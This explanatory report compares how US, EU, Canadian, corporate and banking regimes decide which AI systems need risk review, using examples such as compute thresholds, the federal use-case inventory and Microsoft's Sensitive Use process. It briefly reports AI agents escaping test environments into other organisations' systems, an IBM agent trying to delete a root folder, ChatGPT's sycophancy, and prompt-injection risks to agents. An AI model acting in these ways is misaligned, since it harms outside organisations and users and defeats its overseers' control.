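Exempting pilots makes sense because an agency can't know how a system performs on real cases until it tries some. But M-25-21 sets no maximum number of people or months. If a federal hospital tried the medicines chatbot on 2,000 patients for three months, the pilot would probably qualify. With 200,000 patients over two years, whether it qualified would depend on the chief AI officer. The conditions also don't include the severity of possible harm, so a tool that estimates patients' risk of suicide can qualify just as one that sorts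 claim forms can.

Agencies can be stricter than the memorandum requires. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is piloting a tool that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. According to the VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the department treats this tool as high-impact and applies the safeguards even though it is a pilot.

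### Research and testing under the AI Act

The AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. For high-risk systems, Article 60 requires an approved plan and informed consent, and normally limits the test to six months. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Unlike an American agency, which can certify its own pilot, a European developer has to involve an outside authority.

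Neither exemption was written with escaping agents in mind. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026, agents entered other organisations' systems during tests that the companies had meant to keep isolated. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should update the Act to cover technology still in testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Act's scope.

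Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports differing views on how the EU AI Act applies to models still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation built around placing products on the market, and sees no clear consensus on how regulators' powers apply before then. The European Commission says that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. This suggests that the Commission thinks at least some duties applied during testing.

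The exception for real-world testing may not apply, even though the agents acted in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in one. If the lawyers are right that the exception doesn't apply, a developer would need approval to try a high-risk recruitment tool on 50 volunteers, but would be outside the Act when its agent accidentally broke into a company.

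The Commission's argument from Article 52 is stronger. The article requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's computing threshold, which may happen before release. This supports the view that some duties begin before release, though it doesn't establish which ones.

Others argue that the Act covers internal use. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, thinks the Act arguably applies once a developer releases a system internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. These arguments are stronger for a model that staff use in their work than for one that the developer is only testing.

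Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Constantin reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. It also cites Bloomberg's sources, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

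### High-impact and high-risk uses

A trigger based on use depends on how a system's output affects people. M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. They include diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, judging applications for benefits and controlling the movement of robots that could injure someone. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact has to explain why in writing.

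Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But human involvement still matters, because the AI system's output must be a "principal basis" for the decision. If an official reads an AI system's recommendation, a case file and a colleague's opinion before refusing a benefit, it is hard to tell whether the recommendation was a principal basis for the refusal.

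Annex III of the AI Act has a similar list, which includes uses in recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Developers judge whether this exception applies and have to document their judgement. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

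Europe's use trigger has little practical effect for now. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

### The same task under two labels

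A trigger based on use works only if somebody notices the use. The VA gives its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information. It did not classify either tool as high-impact, so the minimum practices did not apply.

The inspector general's team examined 135 prompts that staff had chosen to share with one another and judged 79 to be clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, much as the high-impact scribe does, and 17 were for summaries. The sample included only shared prompts, and the VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" among the VA's high-impact uses, so the department did apply the label to this kind of task when it was a separate project.

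VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said users were responsible for how they used them. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may go into a patient's record. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and M-25-21 does tell agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy.

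Nobody knows whether the tools harmed patients. The VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspector general searched it and found no mention of AI. But the system had no category for AI, and the VA had no way to identify notes written with the help of a chat tool. The VA has agreed to produce rules for clinical use of the tools by April 2027.

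OMB's reporting rules make high-impact uses of common AI tools easy to miss. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, an agency can report common commercial uses together, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports. It must still report any high-impact use separately, but a doctor who uses a chat tool to summarise a patient's history may not think of it as a new use of AI.

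### Working out a Canadian score

Canada uses a score instead of a yes-or-no definition. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. The directive does not apply to systems in test environments. The assessment consists of about 100 questions, some measuring risk and others measuring what the department is doing to reduce it.

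Suppose a department wants to use a model to decide who receives grants to adapt their homes for a disability. Its answers might include these five.

| Question | Answer | Points, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the department reverse the effects of a decision? | With difficulty | 3 |
| How long will the effects last? | Years | 3 |
| How large are the effects on people's rights and freedoms? | Moderate | 2 |
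| How large are the effects on their health and well-being? | High | 3 |
| How large are the effects on their economic interests? | High | 3 |

These answers earn 14 of 20 points. Other questions cover the project, the algorithm and the data. If the answers to all the risk questions add up to 55 per cent of the maximum, the system is at Level III, which covers scores above 50 and up to 75 per cent. Level I covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II those above 25 and up to 50 per cent, and Level IV those above 75 per cent.

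The department then answers the questions about mitigation. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the available points, its risk score falls by 15 per cent, from 55 per cent to about 47 per cent (55 × 0.85), which is Level II.

At Level III, a human must make the final decision, staff must complete training courses and the head of the department must approve the system. At Level II, the model can decide without direct human involvement, and the head does not have to approve the system. At both levels, at least one qualified expert must review the system.

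To calculate the score, a department has to consider many aspects of a system, and it has to publish the results, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. But any system with a risk score from 51 to 58 per cent can drop a level in this way, while a department that gets 79 per cent of the mitigation points receives no reduction at all. Departments get some of those points for documenting a process, such as testing data for bias, regardless of what the tests find. A disabled person whom the model wrongly refuses might then lose the guarantee of a human decision because the department documented its processes.

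### Counting users

The AI Act puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate and adversarially test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can place a model in this group after considering the seven criteria in Annex XIII. One is the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no threshold. Another is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

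Under the EU AI Act, a model that reaches 10,000 business users meets only one of the criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether the model belongs in the group that must undergo adversarial testing. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) overstates the rule by presenting that number as enough to require testing.

Registered businesses are also a poor measure of how many people a model affects. A developer that supplies its model to one phone manufacturer with 50 million European customers has one business user. If it lets anyone download the model, it may have no registered users. The Commission could consider these people under other criteria, but it would first have to find out about them.

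The user count also rises only after people start using a model. This matters less for slow effects on society, which depend on wide use anyway. But for an internal model that could attack other companies' computers, the count would stay at zero until after the damage.

### Computing power as a substitute for capability

Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about:

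6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is just below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25, and the Act would presume that the model had "high-impact capabilities". The extra text would probably make little difference to what the model could do.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops. Better training methods let developers produce equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would miss more of them over time.

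Another problem is that the Act counts computation for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, but not the computation a model later uses to answer questions. Suppose the smaller model above can solve much harder problems when its developer lets it reason for an hour and run its own code. The model now has abilities that its testers may never have seen, but its training computation is still 9 × 10^24.

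### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Leading developers try to measure capability more directly in their safety frameworks. Each framework describes abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. The table gives examples from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Framework | Examples of thresholds | What follows |
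|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": gives novices meaningful help with making known biological or chemical threats. "Critical": can fully automate AI research | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Can automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost | A safety case before release and, for abilities in AI research, before large-scale internal use |
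| Anthropic, February 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards against misuse and theft, and regular reports on the risks from its models |

Capability thresholds reflect danger more directly than the number of operations used in training, and they can apply to a model with no outside users. But a developer can only find out whether a model has crossed one by testing it thoroughly, so the developer needs a simpler way to decide when to test. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that accounts for better training methods, or after six months' worth of other improvements.

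Even thorough tests may not show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Researchers can measure how well a model answers questions about dangerous viruses, but they can't ethically test whether a novice could use those answers to make one. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

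That was a cautious way to handle doubt, but it depended on the company's judgement. Developers write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results. They can also rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it. The number of computing operations is a cruder measure, but much harder to dispute.

### Which systems each trigger would catch

Suppose an organisation adopts one simple trigger of each kind. It requires a full assessment for any system that has passed the pilot stage, has more than a million users, influences important decisions about people, or has dangerous capabilities.

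| System | Stage | Use | Reach | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines chatbot that five colleagues test with invented questions | No | No | No | No |
| The same prototype with power to change live prescriptions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Public medicines chatbot answering 10 million questions a day | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreleased frontier model that 20 engineers are testing | No | No | No | Yes |

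The public chatbot would get a full assessment under three of the four triggers. The second and fourth systems have few users but could do serious damage, and each meets only one trigger. An organisation that requires a full assessment when any trigger applies would fully assess all three systems and could still exempt the harmless prototype.

### What the US inventory shows

US agencies publish a list of their AI uses each year, which shows how a trigger works across many agencies. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data, lists 3,611 uses at 41 agencies for 2025. Agencies designated 445 of these as high-impact. The inventory omits the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research.

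Of the 3,611 uses, 1,479 were in pre-deployment, meaning that agencies were still developing or acquiring them, and 440 were pilots. Together these make up 53 per cent of all uses and 59 per cent of those with a recorded stage. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a figure close to the latter, at nearly 60 per cent.

These figures don't show that agencies use the pilot exemption to avoid safeguards. They cover all uses, most of which would not need the safeguards at any stage. The number of uses also grew by 69 per cent in a year, so many are bound to be at an early stage. The VA, which has the most high-impact uses, seems to rely little on the pilot label. MeriTalk reports that 21 of the VA's 367 uses were pilots and 138 were deployed.

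The share of high-impact uses varies enormously between agencies.

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Different missions explain some of this. The VA treats patients, while NASA told FedScoop that most of its uses were in research and development because human spaceflight has strict safety standards. NASA's total also rose from 18 to 425 in one year, mainly because it began to report research it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain. Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses at the department, and it seems unlikely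 that no more than two of them significantly affect anyone's health or access to care.

Agencies also judge similar uses differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, called its uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact, a discrepancy that a difference in mission can't easily explain.

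### Uses that agencies judged not to be high-impact

Agencies judged that 110 uses were not high-impact, although M-25-21 presumes that they are. That is about one for every four uses they did designate as high-impact. Many agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that she found this definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would also cover more trivial uses, such as software that puts a case file in date order.

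Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight others gained the label. The new rules therefore didn't lead to mass relabelling, at least among the matched uses. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies again said that the AI was not the principal basis.

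Some of the 110 judgements are probably right, because a presumption is supposed to be open to correction. Outsiders can't tell which ones are wrong without seeing how much weight officials give to each system's output. An agency could find this out by comparing officials' decisions with the AI's recommendations. If officials follow the recommendation 98 per cent of the time and spend 30 seconds on each case, it is hard to argue that the AI's output is not a principal basis for their decisions.

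### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses or stop using the systems. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared old and new versions of their inventories.

| Agency | Change around the deadline | Innocent explanation | What would suggest avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
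| Veterans Affairs | Moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment, or retired them | The VA stopped using systems that weren't ready | Staff still use them |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | The pilot ended or didn't work | A similar tool continues under another name |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | It only files documents | Officials rely on it for decisions that affect people |
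| Energy | Relabelled two Copilot tools as not high-impact | Staff use them for office work | Staff use them for decisions about safety or people |

M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using systems that don't comply, so the VA's changes may show that the deadline worked. The changes were also few compared with the 90 deployed high-impact uses for which the department filled in the safeguard fields. The State Department had little reason to retire a pilot just to meet the deadline, because pilots can be exempt. The Department of Energy's relabelling is plausible for tools that draft emails, but the VA's experience with Copilot Chat shows that staff may use the same kind of tool for much riskier work.

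The table lists only eight changes and does not cover several agencies with important systems. Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its article. Homeland Security was under a partial government shutdown at the time, though agencies had a year's notice of the deadline.

Agencies can also ask their chief AI officer to waive a requirement. FedScoop describes the Department of Energy as one of very few agencies with a waiver in use. FedScoop's example is a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that should not have needed one, because the department labelled it not high-impact. By contrast, agencies decided 110 times that a presumed high-impact use was not high-impact. A waiver takes more upkeep, because the chief AI officer has to certify each year that it is still valid. That could encourage officials to change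 a label instead, but the contrast alone doesn't show that they did, because a use that really isn't high-impact needs no waiver.

### Missing information about safeguards

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* reports that only 45 of the 445 high-impact uses had established pre-deployment testing and 16 had an appeal process. For roughly seven in ten, the agency stated nothing about these safeguards. OMB's reporting guidance required the information only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so many of the blanks may belong to pilots and systems in development.

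Brookings avoided this problem by looking only at deployed uses, and still found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact ones lacked some required information. But it counted safeguards that were "in process" as missing, and agencies submitted most of the data before the April deadline. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much work remained when agencies submitted their data than of how many eventually broke the rules.

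The inventory doesn't give agencies' reasons for moving or retiring uses, so it can't show whether they did so to avoid safeguards. The VA's press secretary told Military Times that the department discontinues any use it can't bring into compliance, but the VA's inventory doesn't explain individual retirements. The inventory would be much more useful if it also recorded why an agency changed a use's stage or label and when anyone last used the system.

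## How companies run their reviews

Someone has to check whether each new system triggers a review, and in a large company this happens several times a day. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten per working day. US agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, but companies mostly choose what to say about their reviews. Outsiders know about the process at Microsoft and Google largely from the companies' own accounts, and about Meta's largely from leaked documents.

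### A proposal's route through Microsoft

A team at Microsoft starts by answering a few factual questions about its system. Software uses the answers to sort the system by risk and sends the team a list of requirements. Some requirements apply to every system of that type, while others apply only in certain situations, such as when the system is an agent or holds emotional conversations with people. Engineers who aren't risk specialists can answer factual questions, such as whether a feature can send emails, even if they don't know whether the feature is "high-risk".

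At Microsoft, more consequential proposals also go to a Sensitive Use review, in which the Office of Responsible AI works with the product team. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office also keeps a list of restricted uses, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing. Microsoft can't deploy another company's application for a use on that list.

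Suppose the pharmacy chain hired Microsoft to build its medicines chatbot. The table compares the review route the chatbot would probably take with that of a tool that summarises office meetings.

| Step | Meeting summariser | Medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The team answers the standard questions | The team answers the same questions and says that the system gives health information to patients |
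| Sorting | Software assigns the usual requirements for an application | The risk of injury also leads to a Sensitive Use review |
| Checks | Standard tests for accuracy, harmful content and hidden instructions | The same tests, plus some that pharmacists help design, and possibly an attack by Microsoft's red team |
| Release | Reviewers look at the results, and the team launches | Reviewers look at the results, and a limited group of patients gets the chatbot first |
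| Records | Intended uses, limits and test results | The same, plus the remaining risks and the reasons for accepting them |

Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 it has handled since 2019. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved agents or similar systems. Custom work for customers made up nearly 30 per cent, and about a fifth of that was in healthcare and life sciences.

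One of these cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers. It needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act for its user. The reviewers were worried about inaccurate work, harmful content, users who persuade the agent to break its rules, and hidden instructions in the material it reads. The product team tested for these problems and made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. That exception could matter because someone who types "summarise this and email it to the client" has approved an email they haven't read. Cowork entered an early-access programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June.

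Microsoft's Copilot Health answers questions using people's own health records. One concern in its review was that users leave out important details. Microsoft gives the example of someone who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to selected American adults because they resembled the participants in its user research. The pharmacy chain could likewise offer its chatbot only to groups of patients included in its tests.

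These cases show that the review process can change a product, but they are less useful for judging how safe the product became. For example, Microsoft reports that tests of Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but gives no figures and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with. Its description of the reviews also doesn't make clear who can block a launch.

### Google's launch forums

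Google's responsible-AI progress report (2026) describes separate reviews for models and applications. A launch forum at Google DeepMind approves new models. Applications, even those that use an already approved model, go through the company's launch software, a central group of risk experts and several other forums.

Google's red team for harmful content completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. A separate team tests new kinds of system, such as advanced agents. Google releases models and products in phases so that it has time to consider safety in different languages and regions. Senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit on an advisory council that discusses the long-term risks of very advanced AI.

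Google says less than Microsoft about how it sorts proposals and which ones go to a human expert. Both companies chose which examples to publish, and the products they describe in detail all reached users. An account of a rejected proposal would show more about the reviewers' standards.

### Meta's plan to automate decisions

Until 2025, people carried out almost all of Meta's reviews of new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and had to approve a feature before it reached users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision", with a list of risks and the requirements to meet before launch. A person would review the project if it involved new risks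 or the team wanted more advice, but NPR reported that the product team would decide whether to request this review. heise online's *Internal documents* notes an exception for the European Union, where the law is stricter.

Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions. According to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*, the company said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. Yet the documents included AI safety and risks to young people among the areas to automate. Both accounts could be accurate, since some changes to products for young people are low-risk, such as moving a button on a screen that teenagers use. But somebody has to recognise which decisions are low-risk, and they can misjudge this, as OpenAI did when it expected the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic to be subtle.

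TechRepublic's headline, *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025), gives one former executive's opinion. NPR's report also includes the objection that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. A questionnaire can partly compensate for this lack of expertise if it asks about facts, as Microsoft's does. But an important difference is that Microsoft uses software to choose the requirements, while Meta planned to use it to give the decision as well.

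Suppose a company receives 1,000 proposals a year and software approves 900 of them without human review. If the software is wrong about 1 per cent of those, nine risky features reach users. The company could have people check a random sample of the approvals, but a sample of 50 would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of the nine. A sample of 225 would have about a 93 per cent chance. The company would still save most of the reviewers' time and would learn what kinds of proposal the software misjudges.

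The leaked documents describe Meta's plans in spring 2025. They can't show how many decisions software makes there now, or whether more faults reach users. Meta could have checked in advance whether software would miss more faults by running something like a hospital's silent trial, in which people and software assess the same proposals for a few months and only the people's decisions take effect. If Meta ran such a trial, publishing the results would answer much of the criticism.

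### Which risks IBM's developers put first

All these processes depend on what developers know and choose to write down. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different teams who build AI agents for users. Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their product. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order. The table shows how many developers gave each kind of reason.

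| Concern that raised a risk's priority | Developers, out of 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would do its task badly | 14 | A team can't fix a fault that it can't reproduce |
| People would stop using the product | 13 | An agent repeats steps and frustrates its users |
| It would fail seriously in live use | 12 | An agent gives wrong information about credit cards |
| The company would break rules | 11 | A product doesn't comply with European privacy law |
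| Clients or business plans would suffer | 9 | Clients worry that an agent will share ID numbers with outside tools |

Developers also prioritized risks that nobody knew how to deal with, such as the many unpredictable ways an agent might leak confidential data. This is reassuring, because a team under pressure might start with the easiest fixes instead.

Developers paid less attention to job losses and the privacy of end users. Fourteen worried about leaks of personal information or intellectual property, but mainly from company files and customer data, where a leak would also hurt the business. One developer had put off addressing the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". A similar problem arose when ChatGPT became sycophantic.

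Even when developers recognised a risk, they had reasons not to act. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, and 12 said that safeguards could make an agent less useful. Fifteen felt limited responsibility for risks in components that other teams had built or that seemed outside their job. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners didn't regard as a priority.

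Many of these developers will probably write about accuracy if they have to name the main risks on an intake form. A reviewer may learn more from asking what the agent can delete. At IBM, the cybersecurity team flagged one agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer's file system. Forms should also include questions about which components belong to other teams and who will fix them.

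In the interviews, seventeen developers said they worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards used language models. One said that such a check meant "introducing another point of failure". Automated reviews that use a language model to assess product proposals could have the same weakness.

Lee and colleagues studied one company, and everyone they interviewed had already worked on the risks of agents, so other developers may be less aware of those risks. Three of the researchers worked for IBM at the time. The numbers show how many people raised a subject in an hour-long interview, and some of the others might have agreed if asked. But the interviews do show how developers explain not addressing a known risk, which a company report seldom would.

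### How banks match validation to importance

Banks face the same sorting problem with the statistical models they use to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. For 15 years, the main US guidance on these models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance grades a model by its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank might measure it by the value of the loans involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulations or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier.

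The guidance sets no fixed number of grades and gives no formula, but it might work as follows for three invented models.

| Model | Exposure | Purpose | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts defaults on $40 billion of mortgages | High | Managing financial risk | Rigorous validation before use, then close monitoring |
| Calculates a figure for a small portfolio that regulators require | Low | Meeting regulations | Fairly rigorous validation, because of its purpose |
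| Forecasts how many customers will visit each branch | Low | Planning staff rotas | Keep it on the bank's list and check whether its performance or use changes |

Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which depends on factors such as a model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. If the branch forecast uses a complicated model and poor data, it has a high inherent risk of being wrong, but the bank can accept that risk because the worst result is probably a long queue.

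To validate a model, experts examine whether its design and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. If the mortgage model predicts that 2 per cent of borrowers will default and 3 per cent do, they need to find out why. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should explain the model's limits to the people involved and consider restricting its use.

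The guidance addresses models as a group, and AI companies could usefully do the same. Suppose ten minor models rely on the same forecast of house prices. Each may be unimportant alone, but a bad forecast would make all ten wrong at once. A company that reviews each product separately could miss the same problem when dozens of its products share one language model.

Parts of the approach transfer less well. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, while the developer of a medicines chatbot seldom learns what happened to a patient. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of financial harm. A model that wrongly refuses 200 small loans may have little effect on a large bank's finances but a large effect on the applicants.

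SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks therefore have to decide for themselves how to govern these systems, and a bank may have less specific guidance from regulators for its customer service chatbot than for its mortgage model. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* says the regulators plan to request information about these systems. SR 26-2 isn't binding, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

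### A form for grading agents

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a way to grade agents that organisations build for their own use. A reviewer scores an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 properties, including how much it can do without supervision, how many systems it can reach, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any property puts the agent in the highest of three tiers.

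Suppose an agent scores 1 on 11 properties but 3 on the twelfth because nobody can undo what it does. The rule places it in the highest tier, even though its average of 1.17 looks safe.

However, an agent can also score 3 because it is open to the public. A bot that tells customers a shop's opening hours could therefore end up in the same tier as an agent that moves money between accounts. If too many harmless agents reach the top tier, reviewers will have little time for the dangerous ones. The framework includes an average score, but under its own rules the average never changes the tier, since any agent with a score of 2 is already in the middle tier or higher. Liu and colleagues apply the form to an illustrative example, which can't show whether the form sorts real agents well.

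### A firm with no review staff

Most firms can't afford an office of responsible AI. In a six-person company that makes an assistant for booking dental appointments, the developer who proposes a feature may also test and approve it, and may have already promised it to a client by Friday. Investors can also put pressure on start-ups, as entrepreneurs described in earlier interviews.

In a small firm, everyone knows who wrote each part of the product, so nobody can easily dismiss a fault as another team's responsibility. The main exception is the language model, which the firm probably rents. The firm can read the supplier's documentation. Microsoft, for example, has published 20 documents since January 2026 that explain the uses and limits of its AI applications and platforms. But the firm has little power to check what a supplier tells it.

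The firm could manage with a one-page form and two rules. Someone other than the author has to read the form before each launch. If the feature gives health advice, handles payments or can delete records, an outside adviser with relevant experience also has to agree to the launch. With 12 launches a year and half an hour of reading for each, the first rule would take six hours a year. The adviser would cost more, but few features would need one. The founder could still overrule the reader or the adviser, so the firm should record when and why this happens.

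A firm's size is a poor measure of how risky its systems are. The US banking guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but says it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities. If a six-person firm's AI assistant serves 400 clinics and can cancel appointments, a mistake could affect thousands of patients in an afternoon.

### What companies acknowledge in public

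Microsoft and Google publish much more about their reviews than most large companies publish about AI risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They searched 539 public documents, including every company's annual report, for statements that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model made the first classification, and people checked the result for every company and risk.

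Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 per cent acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 54 to 70 per cent. Five risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts. Almost no company acknowledged some of the risks the experts considered most severe, such as AI systems with dangerous capabilities or a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Companies in more vulnerable industries were more likely to acknowledge a risk, but even those the experts called "extremely vulnerable" usually didn't. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged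 misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The study covers only companies with publicly traded shares, so it leaves out several leading developers.

The study counted an acknowledgement whether or not the company described any response to the risk, so it can't show how many companies deal with the risks they mention. A company might manage a risk well without mentioning it, or include a stock paragraph about discrimination in its annual report and do nothing about it. Public statements may still affect behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British companies that cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European companies after they had to start reporting them.

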